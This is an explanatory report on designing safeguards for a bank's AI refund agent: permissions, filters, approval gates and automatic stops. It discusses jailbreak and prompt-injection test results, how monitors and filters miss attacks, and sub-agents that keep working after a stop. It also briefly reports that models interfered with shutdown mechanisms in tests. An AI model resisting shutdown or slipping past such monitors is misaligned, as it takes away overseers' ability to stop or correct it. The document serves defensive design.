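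The response taxonomy draws attention to what happens after a failure. Nothing on the bank's list compensates a customer who lost money because of a wrong answer, and nobody is responsible for finding out why the answer was wrong. However, successful preventive safeguards tend to be missing from this kind of data, because no journalist writes about it when the payment system blocks a transfer to a thief's card. The bank therefore shouldn't treat a response's frequency as evidence that it works.

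Ansari's scheme has no clear place for half the list, because it covers mechanisms that operate around a running model and leaves out most of what people do. For the other three safeguards, the bank has to consider whom each would stop. A reply check may work against ordinary customers but fail against a skilled attacker. The card restriction doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, so it should hold even if an attacker fully controls what the model writes. The poor ratings against hostile deployers matter less to the bank, which is the deployer and presumably wants its own safeguards to work, than to a regulator deciding whether to rely on a vendor's controls.

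Of the four schemes, only the hierarchy gives the bank a reason to change its list. The nightly program finds overpayments after the money has gone, so a designer using the hierarchy would ask whether the payment system could refuse to refund more than the purchase price. It could, and the list would then serve only to check that this rule was working. The hierarchy fits unfair decisions less well. It ranks giving a reason for each refusal last, as mere information, though a customer may need that reason to appeal. The hierarchy is still useful here because it leads the designer to ask first whether the scoring rule needs to deduct points for new accounts at all.

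### Five groups for a deployer

A deployer needs groups that match the work of building and running safeguards. The rest of this discussion therefore uses five, based on what a safeguard does in operation:

- **Limits and filters** block, change or hold a single action before it takes effect. They include the card restriction, the reply check and the approval gate for refunds above €200.
- **Automatic stops** halt or restrict the system when a preset condition is met, without waiting for a person.
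- **Monitoring and response** finds failures and repairs their effects. The nightly list belongs here, as would investigation and compensation.
- **Disclosure and explanation** gives customers and other outsiders the information they need to protect themselves or object.
- **Governance** settles who may launch or change the system and who answers for it. The manager's sign-off is an example.

The most debatable choice is to separate automatic stops from limits. Both restrict the agent, but their errors have very different consequences. A limit that wrongly blocks a refund delays one customer, while a stop that triggers wrongly holds up about 83 refunds an hour, most of them valid, until someone decides it is safe to restart. The MIT taxonomy puts emergency shutdowns in the same subcategory as response plans and safety drills, where a bank could easily overlook the design work that shutdowns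 need.

Governance is a separate group because some failures begin with a decision. If the bank switches to a worse model, the reply check and the nightly list may eventually show the damage, but only the sign-off could prevent the switch. Disclosure is also separate because it depends on people outside the bank, who may do nothing with what they learn.

One drawback of these groups is that they don't show how strong a safeguard is, so the bank still needs the hierarchy to compare two limits and Ansari's question about adversaries to compare two filters. Another is that the developer's training of the model doesn't fit naturally into any group. The bank can influence that training only through its choice of model, which is a matter of governance.

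Classifying safeguards also doesn't determine how many of them a system needs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a range of possible controls for each failure mode but prescribes none, because the same failure mode can justify very different controls in two deployments. A museum whose chatbot gives the wrong closing time may be content to correct the error when a visitor complains. If the bank's agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the customer may spend money they don't have, so the bank has good reason to check replies before sending them.

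## Limiting, filtering and approving actions before they take effect

A deployer can stop a harmful action before it happens by withholding the permissions the agent would need, by filtering what the agent reads, writes and does, or by requiring a person's approval. It makes sense to try them in that order. Withholding a permission works whatever the model does. Filters make errors, but the deployer can measure how often. People have limited attention for reviewing actions, and it fades with repetition.

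### Permissions and spending limits

Under the security principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of security measures for AI, treats this principle as an upper bound on an agent's tools and actions, and recommends adapting permissions to each request. The bank's agent needs no card records to answer a question about opening hours, and only the customer's own record to handle a disputed charge. The bank could issue a key for each conversation that opens only the logged-in customer's record and expires when the conversation ends. The agent then could not open the record of another customer with the same name.

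Narrow permissions also make later checks easier. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) argues that filtering alone usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. In Koch's example, a company's purchasing agent may order only from approved vendors. The company gives it access only to the directory of those vendors, and software checks the vendor's number again before each order. Koch offers this as a design method and hasn't tested it, but it follows the same reasoning as the machinery hierarchy.

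Some powers can't be removed, since a refund agent must be able to pay, but spending limits cap the damage it can do with them. The bank's €200 approval threshold applies to single payments, so it doesn't limit the total. If the agent paid €200 for each of its 2,000 daily refunds, the bank would pay out €400,000 a day instead of the usual €80,000, and no refund would need approval. With a further limit of €300 per customer per month, an attacker who controlled one conversation could take at most €300, and would need 34 accounts to take €10,000 in a month.

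Stockbrokers in the United States already work under limits of this kind. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give it to their customers. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must reject it if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold, if its price or size is implausible, or if it looks like a duplicate.

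Each of these checks has a counterpart at the bank. The payment system can cap the total per customer, refuse to refund more than the purchase price, and pay each claim number only once. Rule 15c3-5 also requires the broker to keep its financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't raise the threshold. Likewise, the agent should not have permission to change the bank's limits. The rule also requires a regular review of the controls and a yearly certification by the broker's chief executive, and a bank could adopt both requirements.

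The SEC's rule lets the broker set the thresholds, and a threshold far above normal trading would stop very little. An action can also be within the limits without being sensible. For example, if a customer invents a claim about a real purchase, a €35 refund passes all of the bank's limits.

### Filters on messages and tool calls

Filters can run at several points while a system handles a request. For an agent, the most useful point is often just before a tool call, because the call could transfer money or send data out.

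Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a filter. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the filter doesn't check actions that only read files or edits inside the user's project folder, which the user can review and undo. It checks other actions, such as commands that reach outside the folder. It receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's reasons, so a persuasive justification can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

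The bank could similarly let lookups of the logged-in customer's record go ahead and have a filter compare each payment order with the customer's claim and the card record.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose that 20 of the bank's 20,000 daily conversations contain an attempt to manipulate the agent, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 19 attempts, misses one, and flags about 200 harmless conversations, so only 9% of its roughly 219 flags are correct. At three minutes each, reviewing all the flags takes about 11 hours a day.

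A better catch rate would barely change this workload, since only one attempt is left to catch, but a lower rate of wrong flags would reduce it a lot. If that rate were 0.1%, the filter would raise about 39 flags a day, half of them real, and reviewing them would take about two hours.

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have faced a similar problem with alarms. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2 sets the maximum manageable average at about two, and both classify more than ten in ten minutes as a flood. The bank's 219 daily flags come to 1.5 every ten minutes if staff review them around the clock, between the two averages. One employee reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would get 4.6 every ten minutes, which is far more than the guidance allows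 and more than anyone could handle at three minutes each.

Plant engineers reduce the alarm load by removing alarms that require no action and ranking the rest. The bank could do the same by letting flagged conversations continue and holding only the payments. Staff can review a manipulation attempt the next day if the conversation never leads to a payment or a disclosure.

### Published figures on accuracy and cost

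The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models that these filters protect. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two generations of them. The first, from 2025, cut the success rate of test jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety training) from 86% without filters to 4.4%. Attackers found one serious weakness in the second, from 2026, in 198,000 attempts that took over 1,700 hours.

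| Filter | Attacks or dangerous actions that got through | Harmless items wrongly blocked | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 4.4% of test jailbreaks | 0.38% | 23.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | About 1% |
| Claude Code filter, fast stage alone | 6.6% of 52 real cases | 8.5% | Not published |
| Claude Code filter, both stages | 17% of 52 real cases | 0.4% | Not published |

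Much of the saving in compute comes from filtering in two stages. A filter that uses little compute checks all the traffic, and a second that uses more checks only what the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate version in which the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The total was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second filter on everything. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes while it writes, so it adds almost no compute.

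The idea of screening with a simple filter before a stronger one predates language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 program for detecting objects in images, which used a quick test to discard most of each picture. The drawback, as *Exstill* (2026) points out, is that the stronger filter checks only what the first one flags. Screening can also require a lot of computing. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by its Astra model for signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI describes the computing cost as significant.

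In Claude Code's filter, the slower second stage reasons about each flagged action and clears most of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The test covered only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Other tests of the filter gave miss rates of 11% and 7%, so a single accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

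A filter's contribution can also be hard to separate from the model's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test, commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the filter on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models on average without it, so the filter had few successful attacks left to prevent. The effect of a filter is clearer in the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review.

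The rate of wrongful refusals is equally hard to interpret alone, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score. In a test described in *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Haiku also refused none of the toxins, while Opus refused 76.4% of them and Sonnet 82.8%.

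If the bank's filter matched the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers and still caught 19 attempts, staff would have about 29 flags a day to review. The filter probably won't match that rate, because those classifiers look for weapons requests and the bank's filter would look for hidden instructions in refund claims. The bank can measure wrong flags on a single day's traffic. To measure misses, it would have to add its own test attacks and count how many the filter catches, because nobody knows which 20 conversations contain a real attempt.

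### Handing a risky request to a weaker model

A filter can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of allowing or refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used Claude Opus 4.8 for this purpose. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model can answer most harmless questions but offers less help to someone planning an attack. The hand-over happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

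Some users were affected much more than that average suggests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because narrowing the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the filter with more detailed rules on harmless uses, which cut biology hand-overs by about 85% in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

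A user can easily mistake a weaker model's answer for the stronger model's, so the system has to disclose the switch. Anthropic's apps show a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A business that connects its own software to the model has to set up the switch itself. The filter also reads files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. A bank that buys such a model should test its claims on both models, because its customers may get answers from either.

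A fallback with fewer powers would be more useful to the bank than one with less knowledge. The bank could pass a suspicious conversation to a version of the agent that can explain the refund policy but has no payment tool. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) describes a more general gate, in which the system acts when a measure of uncertainty is at or below a preset threshold and otherwise turns to a person or a safe fallback. This gate depends on how well uncertainty is measured, and an agent that has accepted a false claim may show none.

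### Approval gates

An approval gate suits actions that are too consequential to leave to a filter and rare enough for a person to examine. Google recommends asking users to approve any action that changes their data or is taken on their behalf. At the bank, a similarly broad rule would require an employee to approve all 2,000 daily refunds. At five minutes each, the approvals would take 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 full-time employees.

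The threshold therefore determines how much attention each case gets. Suppose 40 refunds a day exceed €200 and 200 refunds a day exceed €100. Reviewing those above €200 takes about three hours and 20 minutes a day, and lowering the threshold to €100 raises this to nearly 17 hours. The bank should lower it only if refunds between €100 and €200 often go wrong, which it could check in its complaint files.

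Koch gives the purchasing agent a similar approval gate for orders above €5,000 and lists the evidence the gate should produce: who asked, who approved, when, and a log that nobody can alter. Approvers also need to see the original record, since a fluent explanation from the agent can make them trust it too much. If nobody answers in time, the payment should stay on hold, because otherwise payments would go through without review when approvers are busy.

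Banks have long required two people for large or unusual payments, a practice they call maker-checker or the four-eyes principle. One employee enters the payment and another, with a separate login, releases it. The software prevents the same person from doing both. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and the second employee may catch the first one's typing errors.

Requiring a second person's approval works only if that person checks independently. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million by mistake. Three people had approved the payment, but all three had misunderstood the same setting in the payment software. When an AI agent prepares a refund and an employee releases it, only one human has looked at it, so a bank may want two employees to each check the card record before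 its largest refunds are released.

### How well people review an agent's actions

The best direct evidence is an experiment commissioned by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid professional testers each worked on code with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while Claude Code's filter blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

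The testers and the filter mostly caught the same commands. The testers rejected only six that the filter had let through, so for this kind of repetitive approval, using both would have raised the share of blocked commands only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the filter the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where deleting a file would not have harmed them. Bank employees who check payments for a living may do much better than 13.6%. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from a repetitive task. Among flagged real sessions, Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the filter. That evidence is weaker, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm.

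In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one refund in a hundred is a mistake, a perfect reviewer at the bank would approve 99% of refunds. With 40 large refunds a day, that reviewer would see a mistake only once every two and a half days, which makes it hard to stay alert.

The bank can measure its reviewers' alertness by planting mistakes. Airport security does this with software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If the bank added two false claims a day to the approval queue and blocked payment on both, it would have about 60 tests after a month. Managers could then notice a fall in the catch rate before it led to a real loss, and an auditor could also check the results.

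Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect preference rather than a safety concern, but they suggest that people read the plans. So a bank employee should approve a refund as a whole, with the claim and the record side by side, rather than approve each lookup.

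### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A provider is the company that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider builds some of them into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out.

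The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

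A separate article requires deployers to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

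These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they probably won't apply to the refund agent. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no maximum workload, so a deployer could give a trained employee the power to override the system, and that employee could still approve almost every mistake. A regulator could object based on the word "effectively", and the results of planted tests would be good evidence for either side.

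### Utah's acne prescriptions

A deployer can start with strict review and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check only a weekly sample. Detective controls thus replace the approval gate. Throughout the pilot, the system's permissions limit it to a short list of topical treatments.

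If an error never occurs in n independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate is roughly 3/n. A hundred patients without a serious error would therefore be compatible with a rate of 3%, and 500 with a rate of 0.6%. Physicians would probably notice a common mistake in time, but a dangerous reaction in one patient in 2,000 would probably not appear. The early loosening is defensible because the short list of treatments excludes the drugs most likely to cause severe harm.

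An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has higher thresholds. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with the physicians in the first five months. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review.

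The bank could loosen its approvals in similar stages, but Utah's numbers would be far too low. The agent makes 500 refunds in about six hours, which might not include a weekend, a cancelled concert or an organised fraud. A period of several weeks and a maximum error rate would be better conditions. The bank should also return to full review whenever it changes the model.

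## Designing an automatic stop

Permissions, filters and approval gates mostly check one action at a time. If each refund looks normal on its own, all three can miss a fault, and the bank's loss then depends on how long the fault lasts. An automatic stop shortens that time by halting the agent once a measurement crosses a preset threshold.

If every refund were wrong, the bank would lose about €3,333 an hour. The loss would be about €556 if the agent were stopped after ten minutes and €6,667 if it were stopped after two hours. Two hours can easily pass while an employee notices the problem, reaches a manager and finds someone with the right to switch the agent off. It may also be unclear who has that right. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks name an authority to extend a system's use but none to restrict it, though the companies may have one internally.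 With an automatic stop, managers decide in advance what would justify a halt, and software applies their decision.

The bank has to choose a signal and a threshold. It also has to decide how a reading triggers a halt, how the agent stops, what state it stops in and how it restarts.

### The signal and the threshold

The simplest signal is the number of refunds in each ten-minute period, which averages 13.9 but varies by chance. If refunds arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly k refunds is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where λ is the average. The probability of a false stop in one period is the sum of these probabilities from the threshold upwards. Multiplying that sum by 52,560, the number of ten-minute periods in a year, gives the expected number of false stops per year.

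Lowering the threshold catches more real faults but causes more false stops. The last column of the table below gives the chance, in any one period, of catching a fault that doubles the number of refunds. Such a fault might occur if the agent started paying claims it would normally refuse.

| Stop at | Expected false stops | Chance of catching a doubling in one period |
|---|---|---|
| 20 refunds | About 10 a day | 95% |
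| 25 refunds | About 240 a year | 73% |
| 30 refunds | About 6 a year | 36% |
| 35 refunds | About one in 13 years | 10% |

A threshold of 30 looks like a sensible compromise. It would catch a doubling after 28 minutes on average, by which time the bank would have paid out about €1,500 too much. It would almost always catch a tripling in the first full period. A threshold of 25 would be faster, but staff who face a false stop two days out of three will probably learn to restart the agent without checking why it stopped.

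The bank can do better by also counting refunds over an hour. A threshold of 125 refunds in an hour, against an average of 83, would cause a false stop about once in nine years and catch nearly every doubling that lasted the full hour. The bank could then use the ten-minute count to catch large faults quickly and the hourly count to catch smaller ones.

These figures are optimistic. Customers make more claims at midday than at night. If 20 refunds arrived every ten minutes for six hours around midday, a threshold of 30 would cause about four false stops every five days in those hours alone. The bank should set a separate threshold for each hour of the day from its own logs. Refunds also don't always arrive independently, since a cancelled concert can produce hundreds of valid claims at once. And if the software checks the last ten minutes continuously, instead of once per period, it will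 stop the agent by chance more often.

### Faults that leave the count unchanged

A larger problem is that the count could miss the fault behind the €3,333 figure, because an agent that gets every refund wrong may still issue 13.9 refunds every ten minutes.

| Fault | Refunds per ten minutes | A signal that would change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays claims it should refuse | Rise | The count itself |
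| Agent refunds the list price to customers who paid less | Unchanged | Refunds above the purchase price |
| Agent pays invented claims and refuses valid ones | Unchanged | Share of refunds that don't match the card record |
| Agent reveals one customer's purchases to another | Unchanged | Personal data in replies |
| Agent refuses every claim | Fall to zero | A lower limit on the count |

For most of these faults, the bank needs a signal that measures whether refunds are correct. Suppose a program compares each refund with the card record just after payment, catches three mistakes in four and raises no false flags. The bank could stop the agent when four refunds in a batch of 20 fail the comparison. At the ordinary rate of one mistake in a hundred refunds, the agent would be stopped about once in two years. If every refund in a batch were wrong, it would be stopped after five or six refunds,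 in about four minutes, at a cost of a little over €200. A real program would raise some false flags, so the bank would have to adjust the threshold of four to fit its own data.

If the refund count falls to zero, the bank needs an alarm more than a stop. At a steady rate, ten minutes without a refund would occur by chance only about once in 20 years, but halting an agent that already refuses everybody wouldn't help the customers.

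### Stopping on a command or on a missing signal

An automatic stop can let the agent work only while a regular "all is well" signal arrives from the monitoring program. If the program crashes or the network goes down, the signal ends and the agent stops. A train driver's safety pedal works the same way, because the train brakes if the driver releases it. If the program instead has to send a stop command when a reading is too high, a crash or network failure can prevent the stop, possibly when the bank most needs it.

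At the bank, the monitoring program could send the payment system a signal every ten seconds. The payment system would accept the agent's orders only if it had received a signal in the last 30 seconds. The drawback is that lost signals can cause false stops. If the network lost one signal in a thousand and a single missing signal stopped the agent, the bank would have nearly nine false stops a day. Waiting for three missing signals in a row, as the 30-second limit does, makes stops from random losses negligible and leaves only those caused by real outages.

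The signal has to come from the monitoring program, because a faulty agent may keep reporting that all is well. The program should send it only after checking recent refunds, since otherwise the signal would show only that the program was running. Most deployers will want both a stop command, for bad readings, and a stop triggered by a missing signal, for a broken monitor.

Refineries and chemical plants have long used safety instrumented systems to halt operations in hazardous conditions, an example Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point to in *AI Kill Switches*. Each system has a sensor, a logic unit and a device that stops the process, such as a valve on a fuel line. Engineers keep the system separate from the equipment that normally runs the plant, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. The valve usually needs electric power or air pressure to stay open, and a spring closes it if that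 supply fails. Engineers also test the system regularly and estimate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed.

Many plants install three sensors and stop when any two give an alarm. If each sensor independently gave a false alarm in one check out of 1,000, this rule would cause about three false stops per million checks, compared with 1,000 for a single sensor. The bank could apply the rule to three copies of the same measurement. It shouldn't wait for two different signals to agree, because overpayments that leave the count unchanged would then never trip the stop.

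The bank also has to put the stop where the agent can't change it. Tom's Hardware reports that some models have interfered with shutdown in tests (*Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*). A payment system can reject the agent's orders without the agent's cooperation, but the agent might be able to disable a script on its own server.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

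Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, had warnings, limits and people watching a screen, but none of these were connected to the software that sent its orders, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, a technician copied new software to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that had once activated that code, and it did so again on the eighth server. The old code had originally counted the shares traded so that it would stop once an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders that the market had already filled.

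Over about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold, and lost more than $460 million on them. If the loss had built up evenly, at about $10 million a minute, a stop after five minutes would have prevented around $400 million of it.

From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. The monitoring screen showed no limits and raised no automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure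 for halting the order software when it behaved abnormally.

Knight had the technology to build an automatic stop, since it already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. It also had a suitable signal to trigger one. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the software with those entering it. Knight's software received 212 orders and sent out millions, so this check would have revealed the mismatch within seconds. The bank could likewise compare the refunds it pays with the claims it has accepted.

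Knight's staff made the problem worse by trying to fix the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old code there too. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A bank's instructions should tell staff to stop the payments before looking for the cause.

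Rule 15c3-5, the SEC's rule on pre-trade limits, had applied to Knight for a year by then. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls met the rule, but their first assessment mostly listed those controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the order software failed. An auditor of an AI system's automatic stop could make the same mistake by confirming that the stop works without asking which faults would trip it.

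### How the agent stops

Once the bank decides to stop the agent, it can do so abruptly or in an orderly way. Machine designers distinguish three ways of stopping, known as stop categories 0, 1 and 2 in IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What a machine does | What the bank could do | Drawback for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Cancel the agent's credentials immediately | Some refunds remain half finished |
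| 1 | Brakes under power, then loses power | Give the agent no new claims, allow it 60 seconds to finish, then cancel its credentials | A faulty agent can do harm for another minute |
| 2 | Brakes under power and keeps the power on | Tell the agent to pause but leave its credentials valid | Nothing outside the agent keeps it from resuming |

The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Similarly, an agent that still has valid credentials could start acting again. Pausing it with its credentials intact is enough for planned maintenance, but after a sign of manipulation the bank should cancel the credentials at once and accept the half-finished refunds. Category 1 suits an ordinary fault, such as too many pricing errors. Whichever category it chooses, the bank needs the same mechanism for when a manager or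 a government orders an emergency shutdown.

European law requires firms that trade with algorithms to have a way to stop quickly. The chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls this "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any trading venue. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order.

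ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, considers this function essential, particularly when an algorithm doesn't behave as expected, but does not require firms to connect all their systems to a single button. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the broader a stop is, the more disruption it may cause. A firm that can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone will probably stop that algorithm sooner, because stopping it by mistake does less harm. The bank could suspend refunds for hotel bookings if only those were going wrong, and keep the full stop for faults whose cause it doesn't know.

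Cancelling orders doesn't reverse trades. If Knight had cancelled its open orders after 45 minutes, it would still have owned the unwanted shares. Likewise, the bank can cancel a payment that is waiting in a queue but has to ask for the return of one that has left. If it held each refund for ten minutes before sending it, a delay few customers would notice, about 14 refunds would be waiting at any moment, and a stop would cancel them all.

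Trading venues provide a second stop in case a firm's own fails. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks it to because it is technically unable to delete them, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. The bank could ask its payment provider for a similar service in case the fault lies in its own payment system.

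### What keeps running after an agent stops

An agent is harder to stop than most machines, because its work continues in other systems.

If each refund takes three minutes from the first lookup to the final confirmation, about four refunds are in progress at any moment. The agent may have sent one payment but not yet recorded it, and would send it again after the restart unless the payment system accepted each claim number only once. It may have told another customer that the money was on its way but not yet sent it. After every stop, a program should compare the claims with the payments and list any mismatches for staff.

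Scheduled jobs are easier to overlook. Suppose the agent batches small refunds during the day and schedules the payment system to send them at midnight. Stopping the agent at 11 pm doesn't cancel the batch, so the payment system still sends it an hour later.

Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. If the main agent had given ten claims to sub-agents on another server, the sub-agents could keep working after it stopped. They might even treat its lack of response as a fault and start a replacement.

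Finally, credentials can remain valid after the agent's server has shut down. If an attacker has copied a digital key that is valid for an hour, they can keep using it until the hour is up. Short-lived keys reduce this risk, and cancelling the key in the payment system eliminates the risk if that system checks for cancelled keys before accepting each request.

Trading firms must trace every order, and the same approach offers a common solution. If every payment, scheduled job, sub-agent and key carries the number of the agent that created it, the payment system can reject everything with that number in one step. Sub-agents that are still running can then no longer pay anybody, so the bank doesn't have to find each one first.

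Developers can also make models easier to stop. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published on 14 September 2026 for its own models. Under the draft, models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Any sub-agents must work under limits at least as strict as the models' own and must also obey shutdown instructions. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public comment and plans to use a revised version to guide the development of its models from 2027.

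This kind of training would be most useful for an orderly stop, in which the agent has to finish or cancel its work properly. It doesn't replace revoking credentials, which works even if the model ignores the code.

Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how to verify that a stop has worked. At the bank, a program could send a one-cent payment order with the agent's old key and confirm that the payment system rejects it. It should then keep checking for payments with the agent's number until after the last scheduled job was due. The bank could run the same test every month at a quiet hour, when a stop of a few minutes would delay only a few customers.

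### The safe state and the restart

A safe state is one in which a stopped system does no further harm. For the refund agent, this means the agent sends no payments, but customers can still file claims and they see a notice about the delay. Staff can pay urgent claims by hand.

Switching everything off isn't always safe. If the same agent also blocked stolen cards, a full stop would leave thieves free to spend customers' money. The bank would have to keep card blocking on a separate system, or have staff ready to take it over within minutes. Designers have to decide how to handle each function separately, by asking what happens to customers if it is unavailable for an hour, a day and a week.

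Even a good safe state has drawbacks. A two-hour stop delays about 167 refunds worth €6,667 in total, the same amount the bank would lose in two hours if every refund were wrong. Because delaying a refund does less harm than losing the money, the bank should accept several false stops to avoid one real fault of that length. A hospital whose system schedules urgent scans could reach the opposite conclusion.

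Machine safety standards separate resetting an emergency stop from restarting the machine. Releasing the button only makes a restart possible, and someone must then start the machine deliberately. An automatic stop for an agent should work the same way. If the agent resumed by itself whenever its refund count fell below 30, it would always resume, because the count falls while the agent is halted and making no refunds.

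Before restarting the agent, the bank should know what triggered the stop and whether the cause remains. For a false stop, this can take minutes. An employee looks at the refunds in the last period, finds that a concert was cancelled, and records the reason. For a real fault, the bank may have to return to an earlier version of the agent, and Knight's experience suggests testing that version away from live payments first. In either case, staff should clear the list of half-finished refunds before the agent handles those claims again.

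If the agent worked through the backlog of 167 claims in ten minutes, the count would pass 30 and trip the stop again. Temporarily raising the threshold would weaken the bank's protection when a fault is most likely to return. The bank would do better to release the old claims slowly and count them separately from new ones. It could also require human approval for the first 50 refunds after a restart, which would take an employee about four hours at five minutes each.

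### Whether market halts calm or hasten selling

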